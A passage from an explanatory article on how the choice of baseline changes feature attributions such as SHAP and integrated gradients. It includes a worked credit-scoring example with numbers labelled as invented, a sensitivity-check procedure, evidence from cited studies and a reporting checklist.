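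Attributions for single sentences avoid this problem. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero one at a time. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP's direction correlated with the effect at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other probe. Both correlations are small, and the baselines still didn't match, because SHAP compared each feature with its average while the test set it to zero. If a feature has a positive weight, an average of 2 and a value of 1 in some sentence, its attribution is negative, yet setting it to zero lowers the probe's output. Setting each feature to its average would have tested the same comparison that SHAP makes.

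## Checking whether the choice matters in a given case, and reporting it

Changing the baseline can reverse an explanation, as it did for the courier, or leave it almost unchanged. You can rarely predict which will happen from the type of model, so the reliable way to find out is to recompute the attributions with other reasonable baselines and compare the results.

### The procedure

1. Write down the question: which output needs explaining, compared with what, and for whom.
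2. List two to four baselines that each give a defensible answer to "compared with what?" Leave out baselines that nobody would defend, such as a patient with no blood sugar, because they make the explanation look less stable than it is.
3. Run the model on each baseline and check that the output fits the question.
4. Recompute the attributions, changing nothing except the baseline.
5. Compare the results by rank correlation, by the overlap among the features you intend to report, and by changes of sign.
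6. Repeat the calculation with new random draws, to see how far the attributions move when the baseline stays the same.

Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order of checks when two methods disagree. They first check that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then compare the baselines and the rules for absent features, then measure each method's approximation error against a calculation that uses more compute. They regard a disagreement as real only if it remains after all these checks. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but many of those methods compute different quantities, so there was no reason to expect them to agree.

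### A worked example with invented numbers

A bank gives each loan applicant a risk score and rejects anyone above 30. All the numbers in this example are invented. The score is

$$f=44.5-0.2\,\text{income}+0.5\,\text{debt}+5\,\text{missed}-0.3\,\text{age}-0.5\,\text{job}$$

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, the number of missed payments, age in years, and years in the current job.

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Age | Years in job | Score |
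|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the applicant | 45 | 18 | 1 | 25 | 4 | 40 |
| average accepted applicant | 70 | 10 | 0.4 | 45 | 8 | 20 |
| average of all applicants | 55 | 21 | 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 33.5 |
| average accepted applicant, with the applicant's age | 70 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 | 8 | 26 |

The applicant wants to know why the bank said no. The average of all applicants scores 33.5, which is above the cut-off of 30, so the bank would reject an applicant with those average values too. Using this average as the baseline explains why the applicant's score is higher than usual, but not why it is above 30. The other two baselines score below the cut-off. The example keeps all three because many people use the average of the whole data set without running the model on it.

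The model is linear, so each attribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant and the baseline.

| Feature | Accepted | All applicants | Accepted, same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| debt | 4 | −1.5 | 4 |
| missed payments | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| age | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| years in job | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **total** | **20** | **6.5** | **14** |

Spearman's rank correlation ranks the $n$ features in each column and uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature:

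$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With accepted applicants as the baseline, the features rank in the order age, income, debt, missed payments, years in job. With all applicants as the baseline, debt drops from third to fifth, and missed payments and years in job each move up one place. The squared rank differences add up to $4+1+1=6$, so Spearman's $\rho=1-36/120=0.7$.

| Baselines compared | Rank correlation | Top two features in common | Changes of sign |
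|---|---|---|---|
| accepted and all applicants | 0.7 | 2 | debt |
| accepted, with and without the applicant's age | 0 | 1 | none |
| all applicants and accepted, same age | −0.3 | 1 | debt |

No single measure is enough. The first two baselines give the same top two features, and their rankings would be identical if the bank ranked features by absolute size. But debt raises the score in one comparison and lowers it in the other, so an applicant would act differently on each. The correlation of 0 in the second row comes entirely from age moving from first place to last, even though the other four attributions are the same. In a model with interactions, changing the baseline's age could have changed them too.

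In a linear model, moving a feature's baseline from $x'_i$ to $x''_i$ changes its attribution by $w_i(x'_i-x''_i)$ for every input. The sign flips only if the input's value lies between the two baseline values, as a debt of 18 lies between 10 and 21. For other models, checking whether the value lies between the baselines is only a rough guide, but it takes no model runs and helps to find the features worth testing.

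### Separating the baseline from sampling noise

Suppose the bank replaces the average with a background sample of 50 randomly drawn accepted applicants, and draws the sample three times. The results are again invented.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Range across draws | Gap between accepted and all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3 |
| debt | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
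| missed payments | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| age | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| years in job | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Debt's change of sign is an effect of the baseline, because the gap is more than four times the range across draws. Other differences are noise. Income ranks first in the first draw and debt overtakes it in the second, even though the population of accepted applicants is the same. Age is unclear, with a gap of 1.5 and a range of 0.9. With 800 rows, the ranges should shrink to about a quarter of their size, which would be enough to keep income above debt and settle whether the baseline affects age. A bank should use at least three draws for every baseline it compares.

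The trained model has to stay the same throughout. Hwang and colleagues change the training seed and the explanation seed separately, because two models trained on the same data can work differently, and their explanations should then differ too. Rankings for a whole data set also vary with the choice of rows to explain. *φ-Table* (2025) compares rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained rows with one from up to 600, using the same measures, top-feature overlap and Spearman correlation, and reports that the rankings were already stable at small sizes.

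### Explaining only what the applicant can change

The third baseline in the example is the kind that Sundararajan and Najmi suggest for rejected applicants. Its attributions divide 14 points instead of 20, all among features the applicant could in principle change. Matching the average accepted applicant on income and debt would lower the score to 31, which is still a rejection. Matching the missed payments as well would lower it to 28.

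Age accounts for the other 6 points, and an auditor would need to see that. The letter to the applicant should say that the zero for age results from the chosen comparison, since a reader could easily think the model ignores age.

With a background sample, the bank can copy the applicant's age into every row, but this can produce impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Drawing accepted applicants of about the same age avoids that, but the sample is smaller and the attribution for age is close to zero rather than exactly zero. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline and keeping it in mind when reading the result takes extra mental effort.

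### Evidence that the choice matters

Haug and colleagues found that no baseline was best everywhere. They tested on tables of data about phone movement sensors, card fraud, local crime rates, spam and reoffending, with between 11 and 561 columns. They explained a small neural network with integrated gradients, Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network), and a support vector machine with Kernel SHAP. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right and the share of actual positives it finds.

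All four methods were very sensitive to the baseline, except on the fraud data, where every baseline did equally well. Most columns in that dataset come from a principal component analysis, which concentrates the variation in the first few, and Haug and colleagues think that removing those few takes away most of the information. If a few features dominate a model, the methods will probably identify them with any baseline. Haug and colleagues also warn that the score is hard to interpret because 99.8% of the transactions belong to one class.

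Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, criticise this experiment for drawing only ten rows per background sample and for using a single fill-in rule, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the baseline from that of the test. They varied the two separately, again on five tabular data sets, with Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP. Their score is the area between the curve for an explanation and the curve for a random ordering, and a larger area is better. They averaged it over all data sets, methods and fill-ins.

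| Baseline | Separate ranking for each row | One ranking for the whole data set |
|---|---|---|
| five most similar training rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| column medians | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| random training rows | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| rows from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

For explanations of single rows, the best baseline scored six times as high as the worst. For a single ranking of the columns, which averages the absolute attributions over all rows, it scored only 1.3 times as high. The choice of baseline therefore matters less for finding out which columns a model relies on overall than for writing letters to individual applicants. This difference may explain why Hameed and colleagues, who judged by the ranking for the whole data set, found 50 background rows sufficient, while Hwang and colleagues saw individual explanations change with 100.

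The most similar rows probably did worst because the model gives them nearly the same output as the input. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs, so when that difference is small, minor accidental effects decide the ranking. Rows from the opposite class give a large difference, which concerns the same decision that the test measures.

The choice of fill-in values also had a large effect. Replacing features with the most distant values made the model perform worse than one trained on shuffled labels, which has learned nothing. On artificial data, this happened within the first 15% of features removed. Hameed and colleagues recommend drawing this floor on every deletion plot and ignoring results below it. They also add four columns of random numbers to the data before training and disregard features that rank below them. This check is not available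 for a model already in use. When a category is spread over several yes-or-no columns, they add up the columns' attributions before ranking. They also replace the whole category with another real one, because changing the columns separately can create a person with two occupations or none.

Results about baselines are hard to carry over from one image classifier to another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares many baselines on two networks. Fixed colours gave nearly the same results as black on both. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the attributions and the object by 31% on the transformer EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 on a combined insertion and deletion test with a zero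 baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The other two methods' scores varied less, but the three methods ranked differently under each baseline.

### When the choice seems not to matter

In some reports of small effects, the baselines compared are almost the same input. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain networks that predict the solutions of physical equations from an input field, such as the temperature along a rod. They note that when a field averages close to zero, as in their heat examples, a baseline of zero is nearly the same as a baseline of the field's own mean. The same is true of the standardised columns of Haug and colleagues.

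*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) may be another such case. It ranks 10,000 agents in data on one topic from the social network Bluesky. A zero baseline and the population mean gave the same top 10 and top 100 with each of five seeds, with rank correlations of about 1. A third baseline, the features on the first day, was more sensitive to daily fluctuations. Agreement between two baselines is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter if the baselines are close together, so a sensitivity check should include at least one that differs clearly from the others.

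In the other group, a test score stays about the same but the attributions may change. Stiller and colleagues also studied fluid flowing through ground whose permeability varies from place to place. They computed Shapley values against zero permeability and against the sample's average permeability. They scored each explanation by how well the sum of the attributions in a coalition of cells predicted the change in the model's output, over 10,000 random coalitions. A perfect score is 1. They did the same for a substance that spreads through a material and sticks to it.

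| Problem, with 1,024 cells | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline | Correlation between the two sets of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| flow through ground | 0.950 | 0.985 | −0.24 |
| spreading and sticking | 0.994 | 0.915 | −0.02 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline has no meaningful influence on the score, but the attributions from the two baselines are unrelated. Cells with zero permeability block the flow, so a zero baseline gives most of the credit to the cells that let fluid reach the point being explained. With an average-permeability baseline, fluid can flow everywhere, so the whole field contributes. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because in all four cases the Shapley values correlated at 0.955 or more with separately computed integrated gradients for the same baseline. The scores stay high because each explanation is tested with its own baseline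 filling the absent cells. This matched test can confirm that each explanation does well with its own baseline, but not that the two explanations agree.

Kim and Park (2026) report a small effect of this kind in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, for forecasts of the load on an electrical transformer. Their score measures how much the forecast error grows as they remove the top-ranked parts of the input, so higher is better. It was 28.9 when they replaced absent values with the mean, 27.7 with zero and 27.5 with noise. They conclude that their method is not highly sensitive to the choice. The comparison covers one data set and only test scores, so the attributions could have changed more than the 5% fall in the score suggests. In a separate test they changed the background sample ten times for one input from each of four data sets, and the attributions stayed similar. But their method uses only the column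 averages of the background rows, and these averages vary little from draw to draw if there are many rows.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they say is not an agreed standard. The first five items are the model and exact output, what counts as a feature, the baseline and number of samples, the rule for absent features, and the path or coalition sampling method. The other five are the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error and random seeds, a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting.

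Their two example reports follow the list but still leave out something important. The first explains a credit model with 1,000 reference rows and states that there is no sampling error because the computation is exact. It is exact only for those 1,000 rows, and another draw would give somewhat different attributions. The second explains an image classifier and gives an insertion score of 0.74 without the fill-in value. Picard and colleagues showed that readers cannot compare such scores without knowing the fill-in value.

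Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers do not state the baseline or present their attribution as the only possible one. That is fair to the method, but a reader who sees one baseline still can't tell whether the conclusion would survive another. No item on the list requires a second baseline. The scaling of the inputs, the fill-in value and the removal order also deserve explicit entries. For the bank, with invented details, a complete report could look like this:

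| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| question and output | why this applicant scored 40 when accepted applicants score 30 or less; raw risk score |
| baseline | accepted applicants from the training data, with the applicant's age copied into every row |
| scaling | baseline chosen in dollars and years, then processed in the same way as the input |
| rule for absent features | marginal replacement |
| sample size | 800 rows, five draws; the order of the features never changed |
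| fill-in value in the deletion test | the same 800 rows, so the test is matched; repeated with rows from all applicants |
| removal order | highest signed attribution first, one feature at a time, with random orderings as the control |
| sensitivity | against all applicants, debt changes from 4 to −1.5; without copying the age, age gets 6 |

If the bank had tested several fill-ins, it could also report each explanation's average rank and the separate results. Most of this belongs in the bank's records. The letter to the applicant can be much shorter, such as "Compared with the people we accepted, your lower income, higher debt and missed payments raised your risk score most. We left age out of this comparison."
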